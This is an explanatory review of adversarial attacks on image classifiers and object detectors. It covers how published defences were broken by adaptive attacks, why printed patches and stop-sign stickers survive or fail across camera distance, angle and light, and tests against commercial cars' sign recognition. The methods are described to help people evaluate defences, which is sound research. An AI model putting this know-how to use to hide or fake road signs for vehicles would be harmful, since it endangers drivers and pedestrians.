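Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose creators had claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, each under the threat model in its own paper, and reduced four to zero accuracy. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. The stronger one kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with the original claim.

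Masking often leaves traces in a defender's own results. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack is the stronger method, so it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more. The k-winners network shows this clearly.
- The attack fails on some pictures even with no limit on the change. Someone who may replace the whole picture should always succeed.
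- Random sampling, with 100,000 tries or more per picture, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger perturbation limit does not raise the attack success rate.

Any of these signs is a good reason to distrust a result, but their absence is only weak evidence that the result is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, even though some defences mask their gradients without showing all the signs. Other researchers ignored the signs altogether. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) describes a defence accepted at a top security conference whose own figures showed that the evaluation had gone wrong. Changing one line of the code reduced the defence's accuracy to zero.

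### Fitting the attack to the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed for the particular defence under test. Hardly any defence papers included one in 2017. By 2020 nearly all did, and Tramèr and colleagues asked whether this had made evaluations reliable. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, not because they looked weak, and got past all of them. Accuracy under attack did not always fall to zero, but most of the defences added no robustness to the underlying network. The team needed no new techniques. In many cases the defenders had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own.

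Tramèr and colleagues recommend a general approach more than a fixed procedure. The attacker reads both the paper and the code, forms a guess about why the defence might fail, and tries the simplest attack that would exploit that weakness. The attack should target the whole defence, including any preprocessing of the image. When a defence has many parts, one or two often provide all of its robustness, and the attacker can concentrate on those. If the gradient is poor, a query attack may do better.

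The choice of loss matters most. A higher loss must always mean that the attack is closer to success, or even a perfect search will find the wrong input. For example, if a defence rejects suspicious pictures, maximising the network's error may produce a picture that the detector easily catches. An attack can work better if it picks an ordinary picture of another class and alters the original until its activations in some inner layer match that picture's. The later layers then respond to the altered picture as they would to an ordinary one.

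Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate this work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this with *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark in which language models try to break published defences unaided. They had plenty of defences to draw on, since by their count later analysis had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed ones to be ineffective. They divided the job into four steps: get the defence running, get a gradient from it, check with a single-step attack that the gradient is useful, and extend this to an iterative attack. The best model broke 11 of 51 real implementations, while another broke 18 of 24 that experts had rewritten as teaching exercises. Old, untidy code caused much of the difference. Both models date from early 2025 or before and are long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence of what is possible now.

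### Claims overturned since late 2024

A defence called "ensemble everything everywhere" gives a network several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. It needed no adversarial training, and attacks on it produced patterns that resembled the target class, as attacks on robust networks often do. Under AutoAttack, the network still classified 61.8 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first checked this evaluation in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They retrained the network's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and the original attack found one only 60 per cent of the time.

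They then improved the attack in stages on 100 test pictures. PGD with 500 steps lowered accuracy to 54.0 per cent. Building the attack on a version of the defence that averaged the layers' predictions, then transferring it to the real defence, lowered accuracy to 32.6 per cent. Averaging the gradient over the random noise reduced this to 27.5 per cent, and using more steps and a different loss reduced it to 11.3 per cent. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, accuracy fell from 47.9 to about 14 per cent.

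Their first version ran several attacks in sequence and mistakenly measured the limit each time from the previous attack's output instead of from the original picture, which made the defence look too weak. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* reported changes as large as 160/255, twenty times the limit. The figures above come from the corrected attack, which saves its pictures to disk for a separate program to check. Such errors are probably not rare. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that public software libraries often contain rewritten attacks that nobody has compared with the originals, some with subtle bugs. Unlike the error here, most of those bugs presumably make a defence look too strong.

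Diffusion purification, a more established defence, adds random noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images, in the hope of removing the perturbation too. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), the original version, DiffPure, had a reported robust accuracy of 70.64 per cent on CIFAR-10. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found mistakes in how all earlier attacks had computed the gradient through the diffusion model. Correcting these mistakes lowered accuracy to 48.05 per cent when they purified each attacked picture once, and to 17.19 per cent when they purified each picture ten times and counted any error as a failure.

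That last criterion is harsh, because a picture would fail about two times in three even if each of the ten purifications had only an independent 10 per cent chance of error. It is appropriate when an attacker can keep resubmitting the same picture, as a spammer can. A majority vote over the ten purified copies is a fairer measure of the defence at its best. By that measure, accuracy was 39.45 per cent, still far below the original claim. MimicDiffusion, a later variant, fell from a reported 92.67 per cent to 25.78 per cent under a majority vote, because its original tests had not computed a meaningful gradient.

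Kassis and colleagues also tried smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels. They limited these by a measure of visual similarity instead of by 8/255, so the result lies outside the original threat model. On CIFAR-10, no more than 3.13 per cent of pictures survived the attack, even with a majority vote. *TARO* (2026) repeated it and found that no pictures survived with standard purifiers, but reported that its own purifier did much better. Checking such claims takes a lot of computing power. *Keep It Real* (2025) broke a purifier by running an attack on two data-centre graphics processors for two days, after a less demanding attack with an approximate gradient had failed.

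In 2026 a defence failed for a different reason. AutoAttack had overstated the defence's robustness by optimising the wrong objective. The defence adds a dummy class for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Training steers attacked pictures of cats towards "dummy cat", which the defence then reports as "cat". AutoAttack tries to raise any other score above the one for "cat", and the easiest to raise is "dummy cat", which leaves the reported class unchanged. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lowers both scores together. This reduced robust accuracy from 58.61 per cent under AutoAttack to 32.01 per cent with 100 steps and 29.52 per cent with 1,000, although AutoAttack had used 4,900 steps. The gradient was usable throughout, so a defender who checked only for gradient masking could have missed the fault.

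Much current work protects CLIP while it is in use, without retraining it. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) adds a detector to an edited version of the network and tests the defence with an adaptive attack, which tries to raise the network's error while keeping the detector's response low. When the attack put no weight on avoiding the detector, the network still classified 39.6 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly. A weight of 0.1 lowered this to 27.2 per cent, but a weight of 1 gave 34.7 per cent, so trying only the larger weight would have overstated the defence's accuracy by more than seven points.

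*Beyond False Stability* (2026) computes its attacks against undefended CLIP and then turns on the defences, which assumes an attacker who does not know about them. Such attackers may well exist, since CLIP's weights are public. But nearly all of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had already passed a harder test.

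## Why printed attacks fail when the camera or the light changes, and how some survive

An attacker who can edit an image file can set every pixel value exactly, but someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can usually change only the sign. The adversarial pattern passes through a printer, the air, a lens, a sensor and the camera's software before it reaches the network. Each of these alters the pattern, and the alteration may be larger than a perturbation of only a few brightness levels. From 2016 to 2018, researchers argued about whether this protects networks in practice.

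### From the computed pattern to the network's input

A printer replaces colours it cannot produce with ones it can. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this change by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours. The median difference between the requested and the printed colour was 14.4, on a scale where a difference of about 1 is barely visible, and the printed colours were about 46 per cent less vivid. An attacker can plan for this by searching only among colours that the printer can produce. When the researchers did so, the resulting patch for vehicle roofs did better in simulation against some networks and worse against others.

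Distance does more damage to fine patterns. A camera pixel records the average colour of the area it covers, and that area grows as the camera moves away. If a pattern is R cells across and s metres wide, and each camera pixel covers g metres of the surface, the number of cells across one pixel is

ρ = R · g / s.

The roof patch had 256 cells across 2 metres, and each pixel of the simulated drone camera covered 0.056 metres, so each pixel was about 7.2 cells wide (ρ ≈ 7.2). Each pixel therefore averages the colours of about 51 cells, and detail much finer than a pixel disappears. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* that software mixes colours in the same way when it resizes a picture before the network processes it.

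In the previous section's toy classifier, changing every pixel value by 8/255 in the right direction lowered the cat's score from 0.5 to −0.46. Suppose the camera moves back until each block of 2 × 2 pixels blurs into its average colour. If the signs of the weights follow no pattern, the raised and lowered values in each block largely cancel, and the attack lowers the score by only about 0.24. If the cat image is smooth enough that blurring alone leaves its score at 0.5, the attacked image now scores 0.26, and the classifier again classifies it as a cat.

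Viewing a sign at an angle has a similar effect, but in only one direction. A flat sign turned by 70° looks about a third as wide, so each pixel averages about three times as many cells horizontally but the same number vertically. The near edge also looks larger than the far edge, and the pattern no longer lines up with the pixels the attacker computed it for.

Changes in lighting do less damage, because they mostly brighten or darken neighbouring cells together and so preserve the pattern's shape. Sensor noise adds random speckle, and the camera's software then smooths, sharpens and compresses the picture in ways that differ between cameras. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021), the same raw image produced a different perturbation after each camera's processing. Attacks tuned to one camera's processing worked against it more than 87 per cent of the time, but transferred to the others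 less than 8 per cent of the time.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, compared several of these effects by applying them one at a time on a computer to 1,000 altered pictures. They measured the destruction rate, which takes the pictures that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and gives the share that it classifies correctly again after the transformation:

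d = (right before the attack, wrong after it, right again after the transformation) / (right before the attack, wrong after it).

With a perturbation limit of 16/255, changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5 per cent of the adversarial examples made by most methods, and fewer than 20 per cent of the most fragile kind. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80 or 90 per cent of the examples made by methods that use many small steps.

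### Printed pictures and a phone camera

Kurakin and colleagues also tested real prints, using 102 randomly chosen photographs for each attack. They printed the altered photographs on an office printer and photographed the pages by hand with a phone, in ordinary indoor light and from roughly straight ahead. Software then used codes in the corners of each page to crop and straighten the pictures.

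| Attack | Correct as a file, 16/255 | Correct as a photo, 16/255 | Destruction rate, 16/255 | Destruction rate, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Many small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 52.1% |
| Many small steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 86.3% |

The network classified 71 to 80 per cent of the photographed clean prints correctly in the 16/255 tests, so all three attacks still did some harm when printed. But their order reversed, and the attack that did best on files did worst on prints, probably because it relied on delicate combinations of pixel values. Choosing only pictures that had fooled the network with high confidence made this attack fail more often, raising its destruction rate at 16/255 to 87.5 per cent.

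The researchers did not adapt their attacks to the camera, so these figures understate what a more careful attacker could achieve. But using straightened, head-on photographs removed most of the effects of distance and angle.

### Stop signs at half a metre and a metre and a half

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, reintroduced distance as a variable. Their target was YOLO, an object detector, which finds the objects in a scene and draws a labelled box around each, whereas a classifier gives the whole picture one label. The researchers cropped 100 photographs of stop signs, altered them with three attacks, and printed them on A4 paper. They allowed very large changes, up to 51/255 in the single-step attack, to give the attacks the best chance of working. Then they photographed the prints from two distances.

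| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| Single-step attack | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Iterative attack | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS, the 2013 method | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |

Lu and colleagues also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely got the altered signs wrong. In one run it labelled a sign "sports ball" in two frames and correctly in the rest. They argued that a car could take a majority vote over many frames, and that adversarial examples might be a curiosity with little practical impact.

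The figures at 1.5 metres are weaker support for this than they look. The detector found only 28 per cent of the clean signs at that distance, so an attack had few detections to prevent. The three destruction rates match 23, 24 and 26 out of 28, so they seem to be based on only the 28 signs whose clean prints the detector found. They still suggest that these perturbations had little effect at that distance. But at 0.5 metres, where the detector worked much better, the iterative attack mostly survived and cut detection by more than half.

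Another result in the same table suggests that distance doesn't destroy all attacks. Lu and colleagues computed perturbations for 30 more signs against a separate traffic-sign classifier. The single-step version had a destruction rate of 70 per cent at 0.5 metres but only 22 per cent at 1.5 metres, where YOLO found 7 per cent of the altered signs and 30 per cent of the clean ones. They attributed the lower rate to the coarser pattern, which was easier to make out from a distance. The 22 per cent matches two signs out of nine, so the evidence is weak, but it is consistent with how averaging affects coarse and fine patterns.

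The attacks on the detector were also weak because they tried to change everything in YOLO's output, including the positions of boxes, when the attacker only needed the detector to miss the sign. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the phone-camera study, told the news site Quartz that the altered signs clearly interfered with the detector. Nicolas Papernot, another researcher, expected a better attacker to compute a pattern for several angles at once, and someone did so within days.

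### Simulating the camera during the search

In *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post for OpenAI, Athalye (2017) confirmed that ordinary attacks are fragile. He altered a picture of a cat so that the network labelled it "desktop computer", but the network labelled it a cat again when he enlarged it by a factor of 1.002, which adds about 0.6 of a pixel to a picture 299 pixels wide. He then computed a new perturbation over many random enlargements at once, and it fooled the network at all the scales he wanted. When he added random rotations, shifts and noise to the search, the resulting perturbation withstood those too.

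Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, set out the full method, expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for the altered picture x′ that maximises

E over t ~ T of [ log P(c | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖ ].

Here t is one simulated view, such as "rotated by 10°, slightly darker, with some noise", and T is the range of views from which the attacker draws t at random. E means the average over those views. P(c | t(x′)) is the probability that the network gives to the attacker's chosen label c when shown that view of the altered picture x′. The logarithm falls steeply as this probability approaches zero, so a view in which the attack fails badly lowers the average a lot, and success in other views can't easily make up for it.

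The second part of the formula keeps the change small. LAB represents colours as numbers so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to a person. The formula compares the altered and original pictures as they appear in the simulated view, because an onlooker would see them that way. The weight λ sets how much visible change the attacker will accept to make the attack succeed.

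To search for a pattern, the attacker picks a batch of random views, computes the gradient for each, traces it back through the simulated camera to the original pattern, and changes the pattern slightly in the direction of the average gradient. For a solid object, the pattern is the colouring of its surface. Each pixel in a simulated photograph is a weighted sum of the colours at points on that surface, plus a background, so tracing the gradient back is simple once the software has calculated the weights for a given pose.

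The researchers tested the method on 1,000 photographs, each with a randomly chosen target label. They scaled each photograph to between 0.9 and 1.4 times its original size, rotated it by up to 22.5° either way, and varied its position, brightness and noise. On average, the network gave the target label in 96.4 per cent of 1,000 new random views of each photograph, and the correct label in 0.9 per cent. For 200 simulated solid objects, turned in any direction, the network gave the target label in 83.4 per cent of views on average, though the rate was much lower for some objects.

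They then 3D-printed a turtle that the network was meant to classify as a rifle, and a baseball that it was meant to classify as an espresso. For these they also simulated light from half to twice the normal strength, and errors in the printer's colours, which varied from one print to the next. They took 100 photographs of each object.

| Printed object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
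|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, target "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, target "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball.

This was a strong reply on angle and light, but a weaker one on distance. The simulated camera stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 units from the solid objects, a much narrower range than a car covers as it approaches a junction. The network was also a classifier. Two objects, photographed by people walking around them, are too few to estimate how often such attacks would work in general.

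### Why a wider range needs a more visible change

A pattern that has to work from several views can't be tailored to just one. In the toy classifier, an attacker who knows that the camera will be close can succeed with a limit of 5/255. To succeed after the 2 × 2 blur as well, they have to shift all four pixels in each block together, in the direction that suits the sum of their weights. These weights often partly cancel, so each block contributes less.

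| Pattern | Fall in cat score, close up | Fall in cat score, after blur |
|---|---|---|
| Fine, 8/255 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| Blocks, 8/255 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Blocks, 12/255 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The fall has to exceed 0.5. Only the last pattern achieves this at both distances, and its changes are more than twice as large as the close-up attack needed. The blocks are also easier for a person to notice than fine grain. Athalye and colleagues report the same trade-off for real networks, where withstanding rotation alone took a smaller change than withstanding rotation, shifts and rescaling together. Even large changes could not survive a transformation that replaced every pixel with a random value.

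Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), three of the four researchers behind the stop-sign tests, soon met this trade-off when designing attacks in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They computed tiny changes that hid a stop sign from a detector in a single picture, but halving the picture's resolution and then restoring it undid the attack in all ten cases. They then computed one pattern over many video frames, which required large, obvious changes. In one set of 110 frames, the detector found the sign in one frame before the same treatment and in only eight after it. They suggest that tiny changes work by adding up many small numerical effects, while large ones form a pattern that the network recognises.

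Even so, two of their three patterns mostly failed when printed. The third and most extreme pattern worked better. The detector found the sign with that pattern in 37 per cent of frames, compared with 74 per cent for a real sign nearby.

In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) used expectation over transformation to attack a detector. They photographed six printed stop signs at 15 combinations of distance and angle. A conspicuous pattern meant to make the detector label the sign "person" defeated it in 93 per cent of these positions, compared with 13 per cent for a fainter version. All six signs failed at an angle of 60°, which the researchers attributed to not having simulated oblique views.

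### Stickers on road signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) photographed real road signs at different distances and angles and in different light, added artificial changes, and searched for one pattern that worked across the whole collection. They limited the pattern to black and white stickers resembling graffiti. With the stickers on a real stop sign, their network classified it as "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 test positions and in 84.8 per cent of the frames they sampled from a moving car.

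But they had cropped every picture to the sign by hand. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) objected that close cropping and resizing remove most of the effects of distance and angle. Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two standard detectors on the original pictures and videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Eykholt and colleagues later tried looser, partly random crops, and the share of pictures that got the target label fell to 70 per cent. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) agreed that the earlier stickers were not enough against detectors, but extended the method so that a detector failed to detect the sign.

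By then the change is easy to see. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) describes the stop-sign stickers as "far from subtle", and points out that an attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down. This is a fair reason to doubt that attackers would use stickers. But a defender who wants to know whether her network is sound still has a problem, because the network fails to recognise a sign that a person still can.

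### When a printed attack fails

A defender who prints an altered stop sign and finds that the network labels it correctly from almost everywhere has learned only that this particular pattern is fragile. She can't conclude that networks are safer from attack on the street than in the laboratory, because another pattern may survive the same changes in view. In Athalye's cat example, a slight enlargement undid the first perturbation, but the second fooled the same network across a range of enlargements. Eykholt and colleagues accordingly warn against relying on physical noise as a defence.

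She should therefore test with a pattern computed for her own camera and the conditions she expects. Averaging over simulated conditions is now common practice, according to *AdvScene* (2026), but simulations can still rank attacks wrongly. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) found that strips laid around a car worked best in simulation, but a patch on the roof worked better once printed.

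A failed test is also weak evidence if it has few trials. Shrestha and colleagues stuck printed versions of their patches on model vehicles and recorded no successes. With so few trials, the true success rate could still have been as high as 13.3 per cent, so the result is consistent with the 12.1 per cent their simulation had predicted.

A pattern that succeeds in a test will still work only under some conditions, and finding those conditions for real scenes and commercial vehicles takes further measurement. The tester also needs a photograph of an unaltered sign at each position, since networks can fail on ordinary objects in odd poses or poor light. Lu and colleagues included clean prints in their test. Without them, readers could have mistaken a detection rate of 27 per cent at 1.5 metres for a successful attack.

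## Measuring where an attack works in real scenes and vehicles

Suppose the defender has printed a pattern that always fools her network from within five metres and never from farther away. She photographs the sign from 100 positions, half of them close, and records a success rate of 50 per cent. With 90 close photographs and ten distant ones, she would have recorded 90 per cent. She can't tell from either figure whether a car would recognise the sign in time to brake, because that depends on whether the network recognises it from a distance.

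She needs to know which conditions the pattern works under. In *AdvScene*, two researchers at Clemson University define this operational envelope as

E = {θ ∈ Θ : S(θ) = 1}.

Here θ is one viewing condition, Θ is the set of conditions the tester considers, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds under that condition and 0 if it fails. Nine numbers describe a condition: the camera's distance and direction from the object, the way the camera points and tilts, its zoom, and any horizontal or vertical shift of the image. The pattern, scene and network stay fixed. The same pattern may have a different envelope on another network.

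Nobody can test every condition, so testers group similar ones, such as all views from 1 to 3 metres away and less than 15° from head-on, and report a success rate for each group. For an attack that hides an object, they also subtract the share of views in which the network misses the unaltered object. If a detector misses the patched sign in 70 per cent of views and the unaltered sign in 30 per cent, the patch accounts for 40 percentage points.

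### Photographs, pasted patterns and simulators

Photographing a printed pattern is the most realistic method but also the slowest. Each photograph records one position, one kind of light and one background, so a small set can easily miss the conditions that matter. Repeating the test along many routes through traffic would often be unsafe. Bagley and colleagues made physical tests easier to repeat by showing patches on a screen, which they could move and turn precisely, and by using life-size cardboard cut-outs in place of people. But a screen emits its own light, so a patch shown on it may not look like one printed on paper or cloth.

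Pasting the digital pattern onto a photograph of an ordinary sign is much cheaper than testing a real print. Software can rotate, shrink or darken the pattern to make thousands of test pictures, but it may stay clear and well lit where a print would be foreshortened or in shadow.

Simulators such as CARLA, which is used to test self-driving software, let testers control the camera's route, the weather and the traffic exactly. But the simulated streets may not resemble the place where the car will drive.

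### Reconstructing a real scene

*AdvScene* combines real scenes with a simulator's control. The tester photographs a scene from many sides, and software rebuilds it as a cloud of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs. The software can then draw the scene from positions where nobody took a photograph. The researchers use an existing attack to compute a pattern for one view, attach it to an object's surface in the model, and keep it fixed while they move the virtual camera.

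They tested the method in seven real scenes, three with a road sign and four with an everyday object such as a laptop or a book. They printed the patterns, stuck them to the objects and took about 305 photographs of each scene from many positions. For each photograph, they worked out where the camera had been and produced the same view twice more, once from the reconstruction and once by pasting. The table gives the share of views in which the network predicted the attacker's chosen label.

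| Distance | Angle from head-on | Real photographs | Pasted pattern | Reconstructed scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
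| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |

Overall, the attack succeeded in 45.26 per cent of the photographs and 45.96 per cent of the reconstructed views. The researchers subtract the difference from 100 to get 99.30 per cent agreement, compared with 93.54 per cent for pasting. These figures compare averages, so they don't show how often the reconstruction gave the right result for an individual picture.

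Errors in opposite directions also cancel in an average. Pasting predicted about 60 per cent success for close views from far to the side, where the real print almost never worked, but it underestimated success in six of the eight groups. The average size of the error per group, regardless of direction, was about 19 points for pasting and 6 for the reconstruction, which is a clearer advantage for the reconstruction than the two headline figures show.

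The reconstruction overestimated attack success by about 15 to 17 points at distances beyond 3 metres. The researchers suggest that small errors in the model matter more when the object covers few pixels, and they base their main conclusions on nearer views. This is a serious limitation for road signs, which a car has to recognise from much farther away.

### Envelopes around objects and along roads

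The researchers then applied the method to 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of everyday objects photographed from many sides, and 28 scenes with traffic signs from Waymo's recordings of real driving. They changed one of the nine numbers at a time and drew 2,457 views of each scene.

On CO3D, attacks meant to produce a particular label worked best near the view the researchers had computed them for, and success fell sharply as the camera moved away from that view. Attacks meant only to cause some error, or to hide the object, worked over a wider range of views but also weakened. Tilting the camera sideways made little difference, because the patch kept its apparent size and shape. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at some distances and angles.

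In the Waymo scenes, the attack lost strength faster and the envelopes were lopsided. A car passes a roadside sign on one side, so the sign may turn further from view only when the camera moves in one direction. The two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, also had different envelopes in the same scenes. A patch that hides a sign from both detectors in one picture may therefore work on only one of them after the car has moved a few metres. Many of these signs were probably more than 3 metres away, where the method had matched real photographs poorly, so the shapes of the envelopes are more trustworthy than their exact limits.

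The researchers also compared ways of computing the pattern. Patterns computed without expectation over transformation, which averages over simulated views, hardly worked away from their original view. Larger simulated changes widened the envelope up to a point, and most of the benefit came from changes in geometry. Simulating only blur, noise and compression, or only a low-resolution camera, left success close to zero under most conditions. Favouring printable colours made little difference, but the patterns in this comparison were never printed, so this is weak evidence about how useful that precaution is for real prints.

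### Light and colour

None of these scenes included changes in lighting, which are harder to imitate than changes in viewpoint. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) placed a printed patch in an indoor scene, meant to stop a detector from finding any of the objects there, which included a bottle, a cup and a tennis racket. The digital patch was stronger than the printed one, but changing the size or angle had similar effects on both. Changing the colour of the light affected the two patches differently.

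The researchers measured the detector's average precision, a score that rises as it finds more objects with fewer false alarms. In one comparison, the score was 0.40 under a real coloured lamp but only 0.14 when software recoloured an ordinary photograph to match, a discrepancy they put at about 64 per cent. A digital test alone would have made the patch look much more effective than it was. There was a similar gap when brightness varied. The digital patch worked at every level tested, while the printed one stopped working when the picture became overexposed.

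This was one scene, and part of the colour gap may come from the software. The researchers matched the colours with a small network that was trained on 23 pictures and could adjust only brightness, contrast, hue and saturation. Different materials also reflect light differently, which a single adjustment to the whole picture cannot reproduce.

In *REAP*, a larger study from 2023, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues also found that lighting matters. They used 14,651 signs in real street photographs and estimated the position and lighting of each one, so that software could draw a patch on it at the correct angle and with suitable brightness and contrast. They checked this more careful form of pasting against photographs of 44 real signs with and without a printed patch.

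The comparison test is a simple one, common in earlier work, that puts a clean drawing of a sign on a random background and rotates it slightly. The table shows how often patches made three ordinary detectors miss or mislabel a sign they had previously detected.

| Detector | 10 × 10 inch patch, simple test | Same patch, real signs | Two 10 × 20 inch patches, simple test | Same patches, real signs |
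|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

The simple test overestimated how well every attack worked. It was also a poor guide to which types of sign were most vulnerable, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct its results. Leaving out the lighting adjustment on real signs raised the success rate by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. Simplifying the geometry had a smaller effect.

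Lighting mattered more here, and geometry mattered more in *AdvScene*, but the two studies measured different things. *AdvScene* compared which simulated changes help an attacker compute a durable pattern, whereas Hingun and colleagues measured how an unrealistic test distorts the result. They also used one patch for every sign of the same type. An attacker who tailors a patch to one sign might do better, so their figures are not an upper limit on attack success.

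### Testing defences in front of a camera

A defence can also seem to work better in digital tests than in physical ones. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences for person detectors in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. For the physical test, they printed 30 kinds of patch and took 540 phone pictures at 3, 6 and 9 metres, in five levels of light, and from angles between −90° and 90°.

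The attacks weakened with distance. Average precision for people rose from about 60 per cent at the closest range to 85 per cent at 9 metres. More light also weakened the attacks and helped the defences. Defences did worst when the patch was within about 30° of facing the camera, where average precision was 30 to 50 per cent lower than at other angles. A single average over all angles would not show this weakness. With only 18 pictures per patch on average, the test could not cover every combination of distance, light and angle, so it is hard to separate their effects.

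Most defences that did well on digital pictures also did well on the photographs. PAD, which finds suspected patches and removes them, was the exception. On digital pictures, it raised average precision from 31 to 76 per cent, almost level with the best defence. On the photographs, many other defences did better, because PAD tended to mistake people for patches and remove them too. A defender who tested PAD only on digital pictures could have missed this fault.

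### Four commercial cars

Researchers can inspect and rerun the detectors in these studies, but they usually can't inspect a car's sign recognition software. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from leading brands on the roof of a car park. They chose three published attacks that make detectors miss signs and that had already transferred to other networks. They computed each attack on two networks of their own, since they had no access to the cars' software.

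Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs; one car could recognise both. That made 30 combinations of attack, source network, car and sign. The researchers drove past each printed sign three times at 5 mph, on sunny afternoons. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed on all three runs. In the other two, it succeeded on all three, so the overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer in the original papers. Both successes hid a stop sign from the same car, and no attack hid a speed limit sign from it.

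The original transfer rates did not predict which attacks would work. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8 per cent, failed in all ten of its combinations, even though its inventors had reported success against a commercial car. One of the two successes came from the attack with the lowest rate, 18.9 per cent, which extended Eykholt and colleagues' road-sign stickers. An attack with a low average rate can therefore still work against a particular car model.

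But three runs is a small sample. An attack with a 37 per cent chance of success on each run would succeed all three times about one time in twenty. The runs were also done at slow speed in steady sunshine, which is a small part of the range of conditions in which cars are driven.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts all the cars sold by five brands, including one they listed only to conceal which four they had tested. It also assumes that a brand's other models behave like the one they tested, so the true share may well be smaller.

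### How a remembered sign changes the odds

The researchers suspected that memory partly explained the low success rate. They showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars stored the sign in every trial and kept it until they passed that place, but the fourth never did. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for at most about three seconds.

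Suppose a car has m separate chances to detect and store a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds at each one with probability p. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed every time. To make the car store a fake one, it has to succeed only once:

chance of hiding = pᵐ

chance of faking = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

If the approach to a sign has 20 independent moments, an attack that hides the sign with 90 per cent success at each moment has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, chance of hiding it throughout. An attack that fakes a sign needs to succeed only once, so 10 per cent success at each moment gives it a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, chance of working.

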